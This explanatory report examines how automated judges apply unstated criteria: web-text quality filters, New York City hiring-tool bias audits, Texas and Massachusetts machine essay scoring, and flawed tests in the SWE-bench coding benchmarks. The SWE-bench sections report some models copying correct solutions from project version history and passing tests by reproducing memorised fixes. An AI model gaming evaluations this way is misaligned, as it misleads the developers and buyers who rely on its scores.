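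The researchers had another language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Comparing two versions of the same page gives better evidence of an unstated criterion than a difference in pass rates does. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, in which case part of the increase was deserved.

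Some of the problem came from the large model's labels. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the same written instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

### Judging the filter by the model

Developers can reasonably reply to all these audits that they want a good language model, so they can train one on each filter's selection and see which model does best. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of filtered text, runs it on a range of benchmarks, and compares filters by their average rank. This tests validity rather than agreement, much as the Irish researchers did when they had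 butchers bone out carcasses.

The test can also show that the text a filter selects is better for training than the filter's own good examples, which a developer might reasonably not expect. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one model on a large reference set and another on text chosen by a filter that used this set as its good examples. The model trained on the filtered text answered 53.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the reference set. Measuring how closely the filtered text resembled the reference set would not have revealed this improvement.

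The choice of examples used to train a classifier can also matter. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared two classifiers of the same kind, trained on different sets of examples to select French text. Training on the text selected by one classifier produced a better language model, while the other classifier's selection produced a model no better than one trained on unfiltered text.

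But the benchmarks are now the standard, and someone had to choose those too. Of the example sets that Nait Saada and colleagues tried, the science questions themselves produced the best score on the science questions. A filter that gets a high score this way may be good at finding text that resembles the test.

Benchmark averages are also a poor measure of how a filter treats rare kinds of text. The software estimated that only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English. A filter could remove them all without noticeably changing the average on benchmarks written in standard English, yet a model trained on the remaining text might serve speakers of that dialect worse. Average rank can hide large losses even on the benchmarks. If one filter scores 61, 61, 61 and 40 on four tests and another scores 60 on each, the first has the better average rank but the worse average score.

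A developer can partly fill this gap by testing the model on the kinds of text the filter removes most often. These tests won't show whether any particular rejection was right, so someone also has to read a sample of the rejected pages.

### Hiring screens and Local Law 144

A rejected job applicant has more at stake than the owner of a rejected web page. If screening software learns from an employer's past hiring decisions, it reproduces the standards behind them, including any habits the employer does not want to repeat.

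New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions unless each tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules took effect on July 5, 2023. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most selected group.

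| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. They may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, they compare scoring rates in the same way. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but New York City set no pass mark.

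The auditor must be independent. The rule text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in its vendor or in an employer that uses it. This protects the calculation from interference, but it doesn't bring the employer's criteria into the calculation.

Suppose half the men and half the women in the table are qualified for the job. Here are three screens that each select 30% of both groups.

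| Screen | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Qualified people among the 300 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects only qualified people | 120 | 180 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Draws lots | 120 | 180 | 1.00 | about 150 |
| Selects qualified men and unqualified women | 120 | 180 | 1.00 | 180 |

All three have perfect impact ratios, but the last rejects every qualified woman, which is presumably the kind of treatment the law's supporters wanted to expose. An unequal ratio doesn't prove that a screen departs from the employer's criteria either. If an employer requires a license that 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants hold, a screen that checks only for the license will have an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer may then need to reconsider the intended standard by asking whether the job really requires the license.

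Pooling results from different jobs can also hide disparities between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The screen selects 40 women and 20 men for one, and 20 women and 40 men for the other. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.50 for each job, but 1.00 when the jobs are combined. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

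An employer could learn more from a version of the elusion test. A recruiter would read a random sample of rejected applications mixed with accepted ones, without seeing the screen's decisions, and judge each against written job requirements. This would reveal qualified applicants the screen had rejected, and the employer could then look for what they had in common. The recruiter might share the biases of the people who made the earlier hires, so the written requirements should be as specific as possible.

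The latest official findings cover employers' compliance with the law and the city's enforcement of it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the department had found one instance of potential non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the department had missed.

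These figures suggest that the department's own reviews missed most of what a second reviewer would question. They don't give a citywide violation rate, because the 17 violations are only potential ones and the 32 companies may not be typical. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list inconsistent handling of complaints, inadequate reviews of bias audits and little proactive enforcement among the failings. Relying on complaints is a particular problem because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

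The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a commissioner who had come from the Federal Trade Commission and had more money and staff.

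## Automated essay scoring and the Texas rescoring dispute, 2023 to 2026

Texas school districts can appeal a machine's score on a student's essay and have a person rescore it. In 2025 the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35% received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said this affected trust in the system, while state officials said they remained confident in it.

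Texas uses results from the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) to grade public schools and districts from A to F. A redesign in 2023 added an essay to the reading test in every grade. That December the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began scoring most of the students' writing by computer.

### How the engine learns, and when a person takes over

The Texas Education Agency calls its software an automated scoring engine. According to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine learns from students' answers in trial tests and the scores people gave those answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the training set had 3,000 answers, each scored twice by people.

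A reader gives each essay up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The final score is the sum of two readers' scores, so the maximum is ten. The scoring engine measures features of the writing, such as spelling, sentence variety and meaning. One model predicts the first reader's score, another predicts the second reader's, and the engine combines the two predictions.

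The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.69 million answers. An automated engine scored all of them. People also scored 28%, without seeing the engine's scores, and their scores became final. About 10% of answers went to people as a random check, and another 2% because they looked unusual, for example by using words missing from the training answers. The other 16% went to people because another model predicted that the engine's score was unlikely to match a person's. After testing ended, engineers retrained the engine on some of the human scores from the random check and used it to score all the answers again.

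Some answers get a zero under simple rules, and nobody reads them. In spring 2024 these included essays of eight words or fewer and essays at least 80% copied from the test. The rules covered about 10% of all essays and 16% of third graders' essays. The Texas Education Agency's 2023 description had said that answers with such codes go to trained human scorers. Its letter to districts, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), repeated this. By spring 2024, the agency sent answers to human scorers for only three of the nine codes.

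### The rise in zeros

The first complaints were about how many essays scored zero. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reported that roughly eight in ten essays on the December 2023 high school English II test received a zero. About a quarter had received a zero the previous spring, when people scored every essay. The Texas Education Agency replied that many students who take the test in December are retaking it after a poor result.

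The Dallas Observer's *Half of Dallas ISD Students Scored Zero on Writing STAAR* reports that 39% of third graders and 48% of fifth graders statewide scored zero in the spring, compared with about 5% before the redesign, when only fourth and seventh graders wrote essays. Elizalde said that 45% to 50% of Dallas students had scored zero, and that district reviewers using the state's rubric had given some of those essays fives and sixes. In this report's terms, she suspected an unstated standard, and she said the district would struggle to prepare its teachers if it didn't understand how the computer scored.

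The agency blamed the new rubric, which gives an off-topic essay zero even if its grammar is good. The old rubric gave some credit for any attempt at an answer.

The agency's data mostly support this explanation. In the spring 2024 random check, human scorers gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did in every grade. In fifth grade, human scorers gave zero to 47% of essays and the engine gave zero to 38%. Human scoring of every essay would therefore probably have produced more zeros. The December spike also disappears when one spring is compared with another. In spring 2024, the automatic rules gave zero to 9% of English II essays and the engine gave zero for ideas to 21% of the rest, or about 28% of all essays in total. This is close to the quarter that scored zero when people did all the scoring, though the essay questions were different.

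But the random check leaves out the essays that scored zero automatically, so nobody was checking them. They made up about two-fifths of third-grade zeros. A human reader would presumably give most eight-word essays a zero too, but an essay built largely from copied sentences may not always deserve one.

The rubric also makes zeros unusually sensitive to small disagreements, because an essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions. If the engine gives a well-spelled essay zero for ideas but two readers each give it one point, those readers can also each give it two points for conventions. Their scores are added together, so the total rises from zero to six. Dallas's reviewers could have reached some of their sixes this way, with each reader differing from the engine by only one point for ideas.

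### The districts' case and the state's case

Five districts sued the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, in August 2024 to stop that year's school grades. Another 28 joined the suit, but Dallas did not. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District's *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argues that Morath introduced computer scoring without ensuring that the scores stayed valid and reliable. A trial judge blocked the grades in September 2024.

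The districts' witnesses described results they couldn't explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science scores. They said human rescoring raised the scores on many tests they had questioned. The districts also cited an early study that called the engine "not successful". Outside the lawsuit, Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, told The Dallas Morning News that the A to F grades make no allowance for error in the scores.

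*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), from the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, sets out the state's case. Texas law requires at least a quarter of the points to come from questions that aren't multiple choice, and it gives the state 21 days to report results. Students wrote about 15.8 million such answers in 2024, and scoring them all by hand would have cost an extra $15 million to $20 million. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard who advises Texas, testified that the engine does better than a second human reader would. He attributed the falling scores to a real decline in achievement. The fifth graders of 2024 had been in first grade when the pandemic closed their schools. The state's experts said that the early study covered only a first version of the engine, and that the engine met the agency's criteria on every question after retraining.

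On July 3, 2025, the court ruled for the state, holding that judging an automated scoring system requires expert testimony, which the districts had not offered. The majority wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

The agency trains its engine to predict human scores, and when an essay has both scores, it uses the human one. The state's own rules therefore treat the human score as the reference judgment, so a consistent gap between the two would count against the engine. A disagreement on a single essay doesn't show which score is wrong, since a human reader can be wrong too.

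The ruling doesn't establish that the engine is accurate. The majority also held that state law leaves validity to an expert committee, which had approved the test. One justice of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dissented in part, writing that the districts had repeatedly asked for the state's data and had never had a chance to obtain it. Without it, an expert would have had little to testify about.

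### How a third of the scores can rise

People who score essays disagree with one another, and that alone can produce a high success rate on appeal. As an example with invented error rates, suppose the engine and a human reader each give an essay its fair score, the one a large group of trained readers would settle on, 60% of the time. Each scores it one point too low 20% of the time and one point too high 20% of the time, and their errors are independent.

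If the engine's score was a point too low, the reader will raise it unless they make the same mistake, so the score rises 80% of the time. The score rises 20% of the time if the engine's score was fair, and never if it was a point too high.

Suppose a district submits 1,000 essays that its teachers think deserve higher scores. The teachers are only slightly better than chance at identifying essays that were scored too low, so the engine's score is too low on 30% of the essays they choose, compared with 20% of essays chosen at random.

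| Engine's original score | Essays sent | Reader's score is higher | Reader's score is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| Fair | 550 | 110 | 110 |
| One point too high | 150 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 230 |

The district gets 350 increases, or 35%, the same as Dallas's rate in 2025. Texas doesn't lower scores on appeal, so the 230 lower scores count as unchanged and the district never learns of them. In 110 of the 350 increases, the engine's score was right and the reader's was too high. If a person had scored the essays first, the table would be the same.

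In this example, 28% of essays would score higher on rescoring even if they were picked at random. Statewide, about 6,200 of 21,600 rescored tests had received higher scores by late July 2025, nearly the same share. The example's engine and reader agree exactly on 44% of essays, which is plausible for a ten-point total because in the 2024 random check the engine matched the human score for ideas alone on only 49% to 59% of essays.

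Success rates also depend on which essays districts choose to submit. The agency charges $50 for each rescore that doesn't raise the score, so districts have reason to send only promising cases. At that rate, Dallas would have owed about $176,000 in 2025. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that Arlington submitted 4,370 requests that summer and that, in the results it had by early August, scores had risen for 25% of students in grades three to eight and 16% in high school. Dallas's success rate had been about 43% in 2024. These differences may reflect how each district picked its essays as much as how the engine scored them.

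Agency officials pointed out that the score increases from rescoring were a small fraction of all the tests. The 6,200 increases amounted to 0.2% of more than three million tests, but that figure doesn't show how many of the unappealed scores were wrong.

### Third grade

The example can't explain the Dallas third-grade results. The district submitted about 450 tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, whereas in the example only 80% would rise even if every essay submitted had been scored too low. Nearly 40% of the Dallas scores rose by four points or more. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted.

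The jump from zero to six shows how small disagreements can produce large increases. But ordinary variation between readers goes in both directions, and here readers who disagreed with the original score almost always raised it. Careful selection of essays for rescoring could contribute, since a teacher may easily spot a good essay with a zero. Even so, the pattern suggests that the scoring failed on some kind of essay. The automatic rules are one possible cause, because they affect third graders most. The agency could check by listing which of the raised essays had received an automatic zero. The court couldn't have considered any of this, since its opinion concerned the 2024 tests.

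### What random double-scoring adds

In a random sample, teachers don't choose the essays, and decreases count as well as increases. If human rescoring of 1,000 randomly chosen essays raised 350 scores and lowered 230, the engine would clearly be harsher than people. The same split among appealed essays may show only that teachers picked essays that were likely to have been scored too low.

Texas already checks its scoring engine against human readers, and its 2024 random check covered more than 290,000 essays. On the combined ten-point score for ideas and conventions, the engine's average was higher than the human average in four grades and lower in the other four, and the two never differed by more than about 0.2 points. Two human readers gave the same score for ideas on 60% to 69% of essays, depending on the grade, while each of the engine's models matched its human reader on 61% to 74%.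 Some of these essays had also been used to retrain the engine, which could inflate its results, but it did about as well on essays held back from the retraining.

This is much better evidence than the appeals, and it supports the state's position that the engine was not generally harsh in 2024. It measures agreement with the agency's own trained readers, so it can't show whether those readers reward good writing.

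Averages can also hide a small group of badly scored essays. Suppose the engine scores 1% of third graders four points too low. The average falls by only 0.04 points, while the agency's limit allows a gap of about 0.24 on the ideas score alone. A random check of 30,000 third-grade essays would still include about 300 of these essays, and someone who read the essays with the largest scoring disagreements would soon find them.

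The agency could run two more inexpensive checks. The first is to have people read a random sample of the essays that the engine scored zero. Under acceptance sampling, finding that all 299 essays in a sample deserved their zeros would support a claim that under 1% of such zeros are wrong. The second is to compare appeals of machine scores with appeals of human scores, since an agency official told Rinehart that districts had requested rescores of both. If rescoring raises human scores as often as machine scores on similar essays, the engine is not the cause of the increases.

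### Automatic rescoring, and "ferst"

When a student is one point short of the next performance level on a Texas reading test, a person now rescores the essay without anyone having to request it. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* says that this began with the December 2025 high school tests, although a new law, House Bill 8, doesn't require it until the 2027–28 school year.

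The change helps students whose families would never risk $50. It will also raise pass rates even if the engine is unbiased, because students who just reached a level don't get a second reading that might drop them below it. A student who got a zero for a six-point essay may be too far from the next level to qualify.

The rescoring could still produce useful evidence. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts they would receive a one-time report comparing the original and updated essay scores. Every essay in this group gets a second score, so districts' choices don't distort the results. Statewide totals would show how often people raise the scores of students near a boundary and, if the agency records it, how often they lower them.

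In September 2026 the agency raised the scores of about 27,200 students, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams it had reviewed. Five districts and nine schools got better grades as a result, The Texas Tribune reported. An agency spokesperson said the engine had scored none of these answers. They came from questions where students type a number, a word or a short phrase. The agency's experts had reviewed answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules. The spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first".

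These corrections are therefore not evidence about the essay engine, but they do show that simple rules can reject answers the rules' owner wants to accept. A reading question is meant to test whether the student understood the passage, and requiring exact spelling adds an unrelated criterion. The agency found these cases by reviewing answers itself instead of waiting for appeals. But it didn't lower any scores, so the 1.7% excludes answers that got undeserved credit.

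### The Massachusetts error

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025. The Boston.com story *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests. The affected students were in 145 districts.

A teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent there, rescored three of them. Two were off by one or two points, and the third had received zero out of seven when she thought it deserved six. The district told the state. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others. ClassCloud, a software vendor, says in a newsletter that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software was taking points off students who quoted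 the passage without quotation marks. If so, the software was applying an unstated criterion, but a vendor's newsletter is weak evidence.

The error affected only 0.19% of essays, too few to change any average noticeably. A random tenth of the essays would have included about 140 affected ones, and a reviewer could have found them by looking at the largest gaps between human and machine scores. The teacher needed only a few essays to notice the error, because she could compare a zero with what the student had written.

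## Software tests as graders of AI-written code, 2024 to 2026

Code seems easier to grade than an essay because a computer can run it and check the result. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks released in 2023, grades code this way. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a user's report of a real problem, along with the project's code from before its developers fixed it, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

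OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how SWE-bench grades a model's fix for a software problem. The developers who originally fixed the problem also wrote tests, short programs that run part of the code and check what it does. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Others pass both before and after, so they show whether a change has broken something else. The model doesn't see the tests. No person reviews its code change, or patch, which counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

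The user's report is therefore the stated standard, and whatever the tests check is the applied one.

### How tests acquire hidden requirements

The two standards can drift apart without anyone making a mistake:

1. A user reports a problem.
2. A developer fixes it, choosing names for new functions and wording for new messages.
3. The developer writes tests that use those names and that wording. This does no harm, because the tests only have to check a fix that already exists.
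4. The benchmark's builders give models the user's report and keep the tests as the grader. They leave out the fix and the developers' discussion of it.
5. A model solves the problem with a different name or message, and the tests reject its patch.

The pyreverse task in the first section went wrong in this way. In another task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the setting, so their test requires a warning that exactly matches their own text, including the version numbers. They agreed on that text in a discussion the model has no access to. A model that made the setting work would fail the test, even though that is a sensible response to the report.

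Tests can also check features that the description leaves out. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a developer fixed three reported problems in one change. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### The 2024 screening

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three of them gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the description was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks in total, including those with other problems. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench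 Verified.

OpenAI accepted that requiring unanimous approval would discard some good tasks. The best score of its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within groups of tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

Both rated questions were about false rejections or their causes. Developers could use a comment box to say that the tests were too easy to satisfy, but they did not have to rate whether they were.

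### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had serious flaws.

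| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Too wide: tests check features the description omits | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests make failure more likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were flawed, the total would be about 20%.

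In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated a much lower share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. They then applied this rate to all the unsolved tasks and to those that only one or two systems had solved.

Brand and Denain also started from failures and tried to be strict, yet they found flaws in 35% of the tasks they read. They counted one task as invalid because its description mentions negative hours but its tests also check negative minutes, although a careful programmer might have handled both. OpenAI's figure probably deserves more weight because OpenAI used more reviewers per task, but reviewers clearly differ about what a programmer should be able to infer.

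### Passing tests that should be nearly impossible

Some models pass the unfair tests anyway. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

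A model can reproduce details of the developers' original fix because the projects are public and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to do this for some of the fixes, in some cases nearly word for word. Familiarity with the original fix can therefore become an unstated criterion, because a narrow test can reject a good patch from a model that wasn't trained on the fix and accept an equally good one from a model that was.

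*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 425 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 85.0%. OpenAI had found 82 of the tasks flawed, which leaves 418, so the model must have passed at least seven flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, but the score doesn't show which.

### SWE-bench Pro and its written requirements

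OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Its builders tried to make hidden requirements explicit by supplementing each problem statement with a list of requirements and a description of the interface the tests expect (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). When they removed both, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions.

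Ma and colleagues got a similar result on SWE-bench Verified. When they gave Opus 4.8 a formal specification of what each fix had to do, based partly on the developers' fix and the hidden tests, its pass rate rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Telling it only which files and functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%. A precise specification would also help with fair tasks, so hidden requirements don't account for the whole gain. But the model gained nothing from writing its own specification based on the user's report, which is consistent with the report lacking some of what the tests require.

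Added requirements can also be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a larger audit, this time of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and search each project's files then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the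 full set. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

| Fault | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct patch fails because its implementation differs from the developers' |
| Underspecified prompt | A reasonable patch fails because it lacks something nobody could infer from the task |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete patch passes |
| Misleading prompt | A patch that follows the instructions fails |

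Both reviews covered only tasks the filter had picked out. Nobody randomly sampled the other 445, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the set. Low-coverage tests could explain many of these passes. Some models had also copied the correct solution from a project's version history, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June for that reason, according to The Decoder. A copied patch would look correct, so an auditor would have to check how the model got it.

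OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, pointed out that companies had used these scores to choose coding tools.

### Better models expose worse tests

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified's tests were much easier to find in 2026 than in 2024, though the tests had not become worse. To see why, suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them reject every correct patch a model is likely to write.

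| Share of fair tasks the model solves | Score | Tasks failed | Share of failures caused by unfair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 410 | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 275 | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 140 | 36% |
| 98% | 88% | 59 | 85% |

Someone who reads 20 of the weakest model's failures will find two or three caused by unfair tests and correctly conclude that the model is bad at programming. Among 20 of the strongest model's failures, about 17 will come from unfair tests. Such flaws matter more for strong models because they hide most of the remaining difference between a very good model and a perfect one. OpenAI adds that better models can inspect tests and patches themselves, which makes large audits practical.

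A strong model can also expose errors in a benchmark's tests. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from the software project flipt in which an operator meaning "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests copied from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it and requires the answer "false", so a model has to reproduce the bug to pass.

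Experts make such mistakes too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with reference answers from the specialists who had contributed them. The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. After they consulted the specialists, the original solutions to these problems proved to contain subtle errors, and Astra's answers were all correct. With web search, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. A later check found that two problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the answer key imposed a hidden requirement, as some coding tests do. The researchers changed the key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

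Astra's disagreement with the key prompted these corrections. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so two independent errors would rarely match. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the errors may not all be independent.

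### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI's February audit had the same limitation. When a weak test accepts a wrong patch, the task looks solved, so it is unlikely to appear on a list of tasks that a model often fails. Fixing only the unfair rejections can also turn failures into passes but never the reverse, so it can only raise scores.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* analyzed 100 randomly chosen tasks, with help from Claude, and found that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users of the forum software NodeBB register with an invitation and no email address. The tests supplied an email address every time, so a patch that still required one could pass.

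Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three tools' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the patches.

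A difference in behavior isn't necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged only 28.6% certainly wrong. One was meant to stop SymPy from wrongly complaining about imaginary coordinates when a user turned off automatic evaluation. The patch skipped the check in that situation, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

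Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests by having language models invent plausible but wrong patches and write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Stronger tests can add hidden requirements of their own. One of the new tests supplies a database password as a number instead of text, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it. That could be a real bug or a case the task never asked anyone to handle. Yu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having a model loosen tests that depended on details of the developers' fix.

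The largest of these automated estimates comes from Ma and colleagues, who had language models search for any test that the developers' fix passes and Opus 4.8's patch fails. They found such a test for 134 of its 425 passing patches, or 31.5% (the paper gives 26.8%, the share of all 500 tasks). The 31.5% figure is close to the 29.6% that Wang and colleagues found by a similar method, and many of the differences may be just as harmless.

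METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked test results against human judgment. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed patches for three SWE-bench projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They approved only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had once accepted, so METR measured the models against that rate. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written. The models had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, which human contributors usually have.

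| Study | What makes a passing patch count as wrong | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | It fails the project's full set of tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | It fails those tests, or is certainly wrong on inspection | 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | It fails strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Some test separates it from the developers' fix | 31.5% |
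| METR | A maintainer would not accept it | about half, after adjustment |

The studies cover different models, but much of the spread in their results probably comes from their different definitions. A maintainer who rejects clumsy code applies a standard that SWE-bench never claimed to measure, though it matters to anyone who wants to use the code.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that would reject a valid patch, because METR checked whether particular rejected patches were valid, and a bad patch can fail an unfair test. One in 27 is also a very rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 19%.

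An audit that samples both accepted and rejected patches can estimate both error rates. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro this way. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model setups attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches worked. Datacurve reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

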